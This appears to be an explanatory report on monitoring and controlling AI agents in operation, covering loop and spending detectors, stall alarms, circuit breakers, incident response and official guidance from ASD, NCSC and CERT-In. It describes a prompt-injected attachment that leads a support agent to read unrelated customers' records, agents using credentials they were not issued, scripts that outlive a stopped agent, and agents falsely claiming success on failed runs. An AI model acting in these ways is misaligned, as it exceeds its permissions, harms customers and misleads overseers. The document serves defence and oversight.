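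SNAGLINE, an open-source monitoring library, has a similar check on calls. It fires when fewer than 5% of calls are new in each of two consecutive windows of 50 calls. This helps detect long cycles that the library's exact-repeat check misses. By default, that check looks for three identical calls within a window of 12, which an agent cycling through the same ten calls never makes. But after the first round, none of the agent's calls are new. The check for new calls would miss Ana's reworded searches unless the monitor first reduced the wordings to a common form.

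*Beyond pass@1* (2026) looks at the mix of tools, using entropy, a measure of variety. If $p_i$ is the share of recent calls that use tool $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The entropy of an agent's tool calls is zero when the agent uses only one tool. SNAGLINE's optional version of this check raises an alarm when entropy is below 0.4 bits over 20 calls, which requires at least 19 of them to use the same tool. An agent that alternates evenly between two tools scores 1 bit and triggers no alarm.

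A model can judge cases that rules handle badly. Lee and Choi use a simple rule to pick out suspicious steps, then ask the agent's own model whether the run is stuck, because the rule alone would flag useful repetition. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) had a small model review the last three steps after every second step. This increased computation by about 11% and reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops, but it had a neutral or negative effect on more structured tasks. They ran each condition only three times.

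### Work that is supposed to repeat

In the yearly refund check, only the page number changes from call to call, so a fingerprint that leaves out numbers would raise a false alarm by the third page. Polling is even harder to distinguish from a real loop, because both the call and the result can stay identical. For example, the agent might check the courier's system every minute to see whether the driver has collected Ana's broken item, and get "not yet" each time.

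The table shows when five simple rules would fire. For word similarity, the refund request reads "list refunds for 2025 sorted by date page 17".

| Rule | Ticket set back and forth | Reworded searches | 400 pages of refunds | Waiting for the courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | Never | Never | Never | Third call, false alarm |
| Three of the same in the last six | Fifth call | Never | Never | Third call, false alarm |
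| Over 75% of words shared with the previous call | Never | Second call | Second call, false alarm | Second call, false alarm |
| At most two new results in the last six | Sixth call | Sixth call | Never | Sixth call, false alarm |
| No part of the job finished in eight calls | Eighth call | Eighth call | Never | Eighth call, false alarm |

The novelty rule does best on the first three jobs, but every rule fails on polling. The shop could register the courier query as a wait, with a minimum interval and a deadline, and exempt it from the other rules until the deadline passes. It would cost even less to have an ordinary program do the waiting and start the agent again when the answer changes, since waiting requires no decisions.

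### Measuring progress

The last rule in the table requires a definition of progress for each job. For the yearly check, the number of refunds still to examine should fall. For Ana's refund, the monitor could use a short list of steps: order found, payment found, refund issued.

```
after each call:
    remaining = parts of the job not yet finished
    if remaining has not fallen in the last 8 calls -> alarm
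```

For open-ended work, tianpan.co suggests having the agent report its findings, next subgoal and remaining work every few steps. If the same subgoal appears three times in a row, the agent is probably stuck. This is better than nothing, but an agent that is wrong about the task may also be wrong about its progress. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs of agents that operate computers. Of these, 64 ended with a claim of success and only six used up their step limit. It's safer to measure progress through the shop's own systems, for example by checking that a refund appears in the payment records. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly uses a check outside the agent that can reject its work and send it back.

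A run can also waste steps without looping. In the main settings of *Termination Lag* (2026), coding agents that fixed a fault took a median of 35% to 60% of their steps after the first correct fix. They spent most of those steps checking their work. Each check may be a new action with a new result, so neither fingerprints nor novelty would reveal the waste. A progress measure would help only if the monitor could tell that the fix was already correct, and live work may have no test for that.

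### Spending compared with the usual

A monitor can detect a loop from a session's cost without knowing anything about the calls. CNCF's post recommends an alert when a session costs some multiple of the agent's rolling average. Suppose a refund normally takes six turns, and the shop sets the alert at five times the usual cost. By the formula above, a run sends $21k$ tokens in six turns and reaches five times that, $105k$, on its fourteenth. An alert set at five times the usual number of turns would not fire until the thirtieth.

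As with records read, the shop should keep a separate average for each job, or the yearly check will hide an expensive refund. It should calculate the cost from the token counts in the trace, which are available at once, rather than from the provider's bill.

A fast loop can do damage before anyone reads the alert, so CNCF puts hard limits ahead of alerts. For such loops, tianpan.co suggests measuring spending per minute. If the reported $50,000 bill for the accounting agent is accurate, that agent was spending over $800 a minute, which a per-minute limit would catch within the first minute. Albergotti's slow loop might never have crossed such a limit, so a daily total would have been more useful to him.

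### Runs that go silent

All the checks so far run when the agent does something, so a stalled run never triggers them. A separate process has to watch the clock:

```
every 30 seconds, for each open run:
    if the run is waiting for a person or a registered event -> skip
    if time since its last event > limit for this operation  -> alarm
```

The time limit has to depend on the operation, since an order lookup that takes a minute has probably hung, while a long report that takes a minute may still be running normally. OpenAI's SDK can set a time limit on individual tool calls, so the agent receives an error instead of waiting forever.

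SNAGLINE has an optional alarm for long gaps between events, but it fires only when the next event arrives, so it misses runs that never resume. To catch those, the library can update a file each time an event arrives, called a heartbeat, and another program can raise an alarm when the updates stop. However, when SNAGLINE follows a log file, it also updates the heartbeat while it waits for new entries. A recent heartbeat then shows that the monitor is running, but the agent may have been stuck for an hour. The shop needs to check both the heartbeat and the time of the agent's last event.

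Endless text generation can look like a stall too. If the program receives the model's text piece by piece, it can count each piece as an event and stop the reply at a token limit. Otherwise, only the timer can stop the reply.

### Loops that somebody provokes

An outsider can also cause a run to grow. OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, calls this problem "unbounded consumption". SC Media reports that OWASP raised it from tenth place in its 2025 list for language model applications to sixth in 2026. The category covers any use of a model without proper controls on resources, so it includes stolen keys as well as agents. The higher rank reflects growing concern but doesn't measure how often such incidents happen.

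OWASP also gives an example in which the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 at first to $0.50 by turn 100. No single request exceeds its limit, but many such sessions together can cost hundreds of dollars. If each turn added the same amount of text to the history, the hundredth turn would cost 100 times as much as the first, or about $0.10. A 500-fold rise means that each turn adds more text than the last, or that something else raises the cost.

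The security company Forcepoint, which recommends controls of this kind, simulated a runaway research agent. The agent's instructions required it to follow the "related topics" returned by a source, and the source kept returning more. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop for excessive branching, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02.

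The $10 is the 500-call maximum multiplied by the $0.02 price per call, both of which Forcepoint set in advance, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. The source was a simulated lookup, not a real website, and the company says it hasn't yet encountered this scenario in practice. SC Media doesn't report whether the protected agent completed any useful research after its single call.

The scenario is still a useful test for detectors, because every topic is new. Fingerprints never repeat, and the share of new results stays at 100%. A depth limit helps less than one might expect. If each topic leads to ten others, three levels below the first lookup still allow 10 + 100 + 1,000 further calls. A budget for the whole run is more reliable, and a monitor can also compare the number of topics found with the number finished:

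```
open topics = topics found - topics finished
if open topics has risen in each of the last 10 steps -> alarm
```

Honest research often branches at the start too, so the alarm needs some patience.

### Fixed limits and circuit breakers

In this field, "circuit breaker" properly means a control that halts a run because its behaviour matches a failure pattern. Some sources use the term more broadly. freeCodeCamp uses it for a cap on turns and tokens, and Forcepoint's recommendations include step, depth and cost limits under it. A fixed limit will end a healthy run that is unusually long, while a circuit breaker should let it continue.

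tianpan.co compares a step limit to a household fuse that blows after the damage and that people replace with a bigger one. When a difficult job hits the limit, the team doubles it, and the next runaway loop can do twice as much damage. With a growing history, the damage is closer to four times as much. The developers behind *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) had a related experience. Their agent kept trying to read a file that didn't exist, and their existing counters were too coarse to catch it, so they added fingerprints that stop such a loop within three repetitions.

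A circuit breaker can't replace the fixed limit. SNAGLINE is built so that a fault in the monitor never stops the agent, which is sensible for monitoring week-long jobs. But if the service that decides whether to pause a run doesn't respond, the run continues unchecked. The agent program therefore needs its own limit that works without the monitor.

Because a circuit breaker fires early, it also has time to warn the agent about the repetition and check the next call. If the repetition continues, the monitor has stronger evidence of a loop, though the check takes one more step. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs DNA analysis software with an open model, the warning ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases. Lee and Choi had less success with a small model operating a desktop, which repeated the exact same action after 61.5% of warnings.

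### How often the detectors are wrong

No one seems to have published how often a live loop detector misses real loops or stops healthy runs in deployed agents. The available figures come from artificial tests or measure something slightly different.

SNAGLINE reports perfect scores, but on 76 short runs that its developer generated. Only four were meant to trigger the loop detector, and 36 were healthy. Even if the healthy runs had been a random sample of real work, zero false alarms in 36 runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. Lee and Choi report that loop recovery was triggered in 26.6% of their agent's steps, but they don't say how many of those steps were in real loops. Khan and Khan trained a detector on a model's internal activity and reached an AUROC of 0.840, using only 35 examples with approximate labels. The shop could use such a detector only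 if it ran the model itself.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) compares detectors of repeated text with human reviewers, who judged 81 model outputs without knowing the detectors' results and found repetition in 44. One detector raised a single false alarm but missed 18 of the 44. Another raised five false alarms, four of them on lines that became empty when the software standardised the text. The first two reviewers disagreed about 12 outputs, so even plain repetition isn't always easy to recognise. An agent's calls are harder to judge because the reviewer also has to know whether the job required them.

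Detectors that predict any kind of failure have better evidence behind them. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to stop coding runs that were likely to fail. With its threshold set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens. *EET* (2026), which uses experience from earlier runs to decide when to stop, reduced the cost of coding agents by 19.3% to 55.1% and lost at most 0.2% of the solved problems. Both tests had a clear standard of success because coding benchmarks can check whether the final program works. Neither test shows how many of the stopped runs were looping.

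## What should happen after an alarm, and who is responsible?

An alarm may be false, so shutting the agent down every time would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. But if an alarm is only logged, it protects nobody until someone reads the log. The organization running the agent needs a range of responses between these two, and it has to decide in advance which alarm triggers which response and who can order it.

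### Responses from mild to severe

| Response | Alarm that could justify it | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | One refused query | Nobody may read the entry |
| Warn the agent | Three identical searches | The agent may ignore the warning |
| Refuse the call | A refund to an unlisted account | The agent may try another route |
| Pause for a person | Thirteen customers' records read for one ticket | The customer waits |
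| Revoke the credential | A login with a password the agent was not issued | Other programs that use the credential stop too |
| End the run and its child runs | Repetition that continues after a warning, or a spent budget | Unfinished work and lost evidence |
| Undo the effects | A confirmed duplicate refund | The correction may itself be wrong |

The right response also depends on what is at stake. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. An agent may trigger the same rule by opening an order record or a passport scan it doesn't need, but only the passport scan would justify waking someone up.

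Warning the agent works better for loops than for out-of-scope data access. A looping agent may change course when told that it is repeating itself, but an agent warned about accessing a passport scan already has the scan. If prompt injection caused the read, the agent may also follow the planted instruction instead of the warning.

The agency also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the shop could take away the agent's refund tool but let it keep answering questions about deliveries.

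If the agent logged in with a password it had found, revoking the agent's own credential isn't enough, because another run could find the same password. In its October advisory, CERT-In asks AI companies to block any such credential from all future runs, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*. The password's owner still has to change it.

Ending a run doesn't necessarily end the runs it started. The program has to stop those too, which it can do only if the trace records each run's parent. The shop can restore an address from a backup, but some effects, such as sent emails, are permanent.

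### What a sudden stop can break

Suppose the agent marks order 4471 as refunded, and the program ends the run before the payment goes out. Ana's record now shows a refund she hasn't received. It's safer to stop between operations, and to finish or reverse any change already begun. If the payment request has already gone out, the payment service may still carry it out, so staff have to check with the service before trying again.

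A stop can also destroy evidence. Programs that send log entries in batches may lose the last batch, and a temporary sandbox may delete its files when it closes. If it is safe to wait, the shop should save the trace, the files and the exact model version before stopping the system. A pause helps because it leaves this evidence in place.

Other work may depend on the run. A delivery agent waiting for the refund might keep checking its status and start a loop of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents so that some functions keep working when others fail.

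Scripts that an agent has started may also keep running after the agent is stopped. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, but a script that is already running can continue to read the database. Cutting network access as well blocks the script from the database, but it can still change files on its own machine. After a stop, someone should therefore check the database and operating system logs for further activity.

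### Why a billing alert stops nothing

A billing alert is a message that spending has passed a set amount. The provider keeps accepting calls after sending it, so a loop that costs $50 a minute will cost another $1,500 if nobody acts on the alert for half an hour.

A prepaid balance no longer limits spending if automatic top-ups keep refilling the account, as they did for Albergotti. The shop can restore the limit by switching off top-ups or capping their total.

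However, if the shop's three agents share an account with a hard limit, a loop in the reporting agent could use up that limit and leave the support agent without a model. The shop should therefore set smaller limits for each run and each agent, and keep the account limit as a last resort.

Spending alerts often go to finance because finance pays the bill. An accountant can see that costs have doubled, but the bill seldom shows whether the cause was a loop, a stolen key or a busy week. The security team could match the API calls to known runs, but may not hear about the problem until the end of the month. The company should send the alert to both teams and include the names of the agent and the credential involved.

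### Following an access alarm

Suppose again that a ticket names customer 4411 and the agent reads one customer's record after another. The shop has no gate that limits reads to the customer named in the ticket, but it pauses any run that reads more than 12 distinct records. By the time the run pauses, after the thirteenth read, the agent has seen the records of 12 customers unrelated to the ticket.

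A security analyst first has to triage the alarm, which means deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. The yearly refund check would also exceed the limit, so the analyst opens the request and finds a question about one late delivery. In the trace, the extra reads began right after the agent opened an attachment. The attachment contains an instruction to look up the accounts listed after it, so prompt injection is the likely cause.

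The analyst's next job is containment, which means keeping the problem from spreading. The paused run can't make more calls, but other runs may have opened the same attachment. The analyst searches for those runs, pauses the two that turn up, revokes the credentials of all three and blocks new tickets from the same sender from reaching the agent. The analyst also copies the logs before anyone restarts anything.

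The trace lists 12 customers, but a script could have read others without leaving an entry there. To check, the analyst looks up every read that the database logged under the agent's credential. The analyst also checks which fields came back, since a passport scan is more serious than an order date, and whether any data left the shop. No email went out, but the records did go to the model provider, because the program sends every tool result to the model. Someone therefore has to check that the shop's contract with the provider covers these records.

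The shop's data protection lead then decides whether to inform the regulator or the 12 customers, while the developers correct the permission. Lowering the limit to three records would reduce the damage next time, but a credential that covers only the customer on the ticket would prevent it. CERT-In similarly wants organisations to give each run its own short-lived identity.

Finally, the developers turn the ticket into a test with invented customers, which the agent passes if it reads only the right customer's record. They add a second test with a ticket from a customer who has two accounts, because a fix that blocked the agent from reading any second record would pass the first test but fail this one. The analyst also keeps watching for the attachment. Mint reports that CERT-In tells organisations to expect repeat attempts "within days to weeks" after a breach, and to treat a system as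 compromised until it is "forensically cleared".

### Following a loop alarm

Now suppose the payment service pays Ana her $40 refund, but its confirmation never arrives. The agent gets a timeout error and tries again. After the third identical call, the loop detector pauses the run.

The analyst first checks whether the repeated call changes anything, because repeated refunds need immediate attention, while repeated lookups of order 4471 could wait until morning. Nine other runs show the same error, which suggests that the fault is in the payment service rather than the agent, so the analyst disables the refund tool in every run and leaves the other tools on.

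The trace shows three errors, but the payment service's records show that Ana received three payments of $40, which is $80 too much. Staff check the other nine refunds in the same way. They reverse the extra payments themselves rather than leaving this to the agent, because its history still shows every attempt as failed. They also have to add the real result to that history before the run resumes, or the agent may pay Ana a fourth time.

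The shop tells Ana about the correction, asks finance to adjust the accounts and reports the fault to the payment company. It probably has no data breach to report because nobody gained access to personal data.

A more sensitive detector that fired at the second call would still have let Ana receive one payment too many, so the developers make every retry reuse the same idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognise duplicates. They also tell the program to treat a timeout as an unknown result and to check the payment records before trying again. Their new test uses a fake payment service that pays but never responds. The agent passes if it makes exactly one refund and hands the ticket to a person.

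### Who does what

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security framework rather than as a separate discipline. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC similarly wants agent logs to be part of security operations and incident response.

Many companies already gather alerts from laptops, logins and networks in a security information and event management system (SIEM). If the shop sends its agent alerts there too, the analyst can see whether someone also used the support agent's credential from an unfamiliar address. Each alert should identify the run, the agent, the credential, the rule that fired and any action the program has taken.

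The security team may not know whether a refund agent should be reading other people's complaints, though, so the people who run customer support also need a role. In May, the NCSC told organisations to settle five responsibilities before an agent gets access to real systems and data, according to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*. The shop might divide them like this:

| Responsibility | Who has it in the shop |
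|---|---|
| Owning the agent | Head of customer support |
| Approving its access | Manager of the customer database |
| Monitoring its behaviour | Security team |
| Reviewing incidents | Security team, with data protection and finance |
| Stopping it | Security analyst on duty or support shift manager |

The agent's owner shouldn't be the only person who can stop it, because that person also has to answer for any refunds delayed by stopping it. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports that CERT-In recommends an independent operator who can stop or restart the agent during AI companies' test runs. Someone has to be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", as Harshil Parikh says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Parikh works for Checkmarx, which sells security products.

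Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents contribute to one mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical payment error that results from a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. The logs are too fragmented to show which agent caused it. The shop could avoid arguments about responsibility by naming one owner for the whole refund process.

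Other organisations may also need to reach that owner. The NCSC advises making it easy for third parties to identify where an agent's traffic comes from, according to Professional Security. The courier would then know whom to call if the shop's agent misbehaved in its system. Someone at the shop should also check the inbox for such warnings, which can otherwise go unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for almost 36 hours.

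### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance from May, written with its five partner agencies, has the longest list of measures. It recommends that operators monitor everything an agent does, including its internal steps, and use rules or baselines that trigger alerts or pauses. Operators should compare the agent's own reports with system logs and hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it. A person should also approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

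Two shorter Australian notices followed. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for visibility throughout a task, which could include live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt the agent. Its 11 August notice, issued after the gym-booking incident, recommended that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with outside services or other users.

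The NCSC's August advice is interim, pending formal guidance. Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the advice begins with how much autonomy the agent needs, because an agent that acts more freely can do more damage and requires stronger controls. The NCSC also tells organisations not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. In its May text, it says more bluntly that an agent isn't ready for use if the organisation can't understand, monitor or control the agent's actions.

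CERT-In gives the most specific conditions for stopping. According to Hindustan Times, it wants AI companies to build automatic stops into their test runs, so that a run ends when the agent reaches a system outside the test, obtains someone else's credentials, or reports being stuck. The Indian Express describes the last trigger as "a failure signal". The first two triggers are clear signs of out-of-scope access. The third is weaker protection against loops, because many looping agents never report that they're stuck.

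CERT-In recommends that other organisations watch the traffic between programs second by second for bursts of probing, bulk downloads and waves of automated sign-ups. In an earlier blueprint (CERT-In, 2026), it warned that organisations can no longer rely on periodic assessments alone.

NIST's project on agent identity and authorisation is at an earlier stage and hasn't yet produced any requirements for alarms.

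The Australian, British and Indian agencies all want records of what agents do, monitoring while they work and a person who can stop them, but they give little help with setting limits. The Australian guidance recommends rate limits that interrupt long tasks but doesn't specify a maximum length, or how far an agent has to depart from its baseline to trigger an alarm. CERT-In's numbers are mostly deadlines, and organisations have to decide for themselves how many records count as a bulk download. This is partly unavoidable, since 4,000 records would be normal for the yearly check but alarming for a refund. But it also means a company can follow all the advice and still set its limits so high that no alarm ever fires.

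### Legal duties on logs and notification

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". Stopping it in the middle of a payment might not achieve that.

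The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only handles refunds probably isn't high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop let it assess customers' creditworthiness for instalment plans, because the Act lists that use.

Existing data-breach rules apply to incidents caused by AI agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised access, so an agent that deletes customer records can cause a breach even if nobody reads them. Article 33 gives a company 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without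 undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version is in force.

The shop might conclude that the risk to the 12 customers was low because their records never reached the attacker. It would still have to document the incident if it counted as a breach. If the agent had emailed the records to the sender of the ticket, the shop would almost certainly have to notify the regulator.

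India's reporting deadline is much shorter, at six hours after an organisation notices an incident. The law firm JSA (2026) notes that CERT-In can require organisations to report unauthorised access. Six hours may not be enough to identify every affected record, so the security team needs to be able to search its traces quickly.

CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. Services Australia learned of the breach of its portal after 83 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine by then. To limit the privacy risk, the shop could keep short entries for 180 days and delete most of the full text sooner.

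### Automatic shutdown or human review?

The main argument for automatic shutdown is that an agent may act faster than people can review its actions, which also makes problems harder to spot, as the NCSC warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. CERT-In says that a review after the event "can miss activity that a model's reasoning makes appear legitimate". A rule that automatically stops any run using a credential it wasn't issued doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

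The argument for human review is that shutdowns can also do damage, and most alarms may be false when violations are rare. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, says that copying attackers' methods risks "breaking things". The NCSC suggests estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones, which often only advise a person. Chismon wants more research into proving that an action is low-risk, for example by showing that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. He is discussing AI agents that defend computer systems, but the same problem arises when a monitor shuts down an agent, because someone has to know what else depends on that agent.

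A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Let $p$ be the chance that an alarm is true, $H$ the harm a faulty run would do while it waits for review, and $S$ the cost of stopping a healthy run. If stopping prevents the harm, an immediate stop is better when

$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{S}{S+H}.$$

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and a needless stop costs $50. If a looping run costs $800 a minute, $H$ is $8,000, so an immediate stop is worthwhile even if only 1 alarm in 100 is true. If it costs $100 a day, as Albergotti's did on bad days, $H$ is about 70 cents, so the program should wait for the review unless the alarm is nearly 99% likely to be true.

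CERT-In recommends both automatic stops and a human operator, but its stopping rules are for test runs, where no customer is waiting and $S$ is small. For a support agent, an automatic pause is often a good compromise. It stops further calls immediately and lets a person decide whether to end the run, revoke credentials or undo changes. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

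A pause only works if the program stays paused until someone responds. If the alarm goes off at 3 a.m., Ana's refund might have to wait until the morning shift. The shop can probably accept that delay for refunds, but if an agent handles something that can't wait, such as stopping a parcel before it leaves the warehouse, someone has to be on duty at night.
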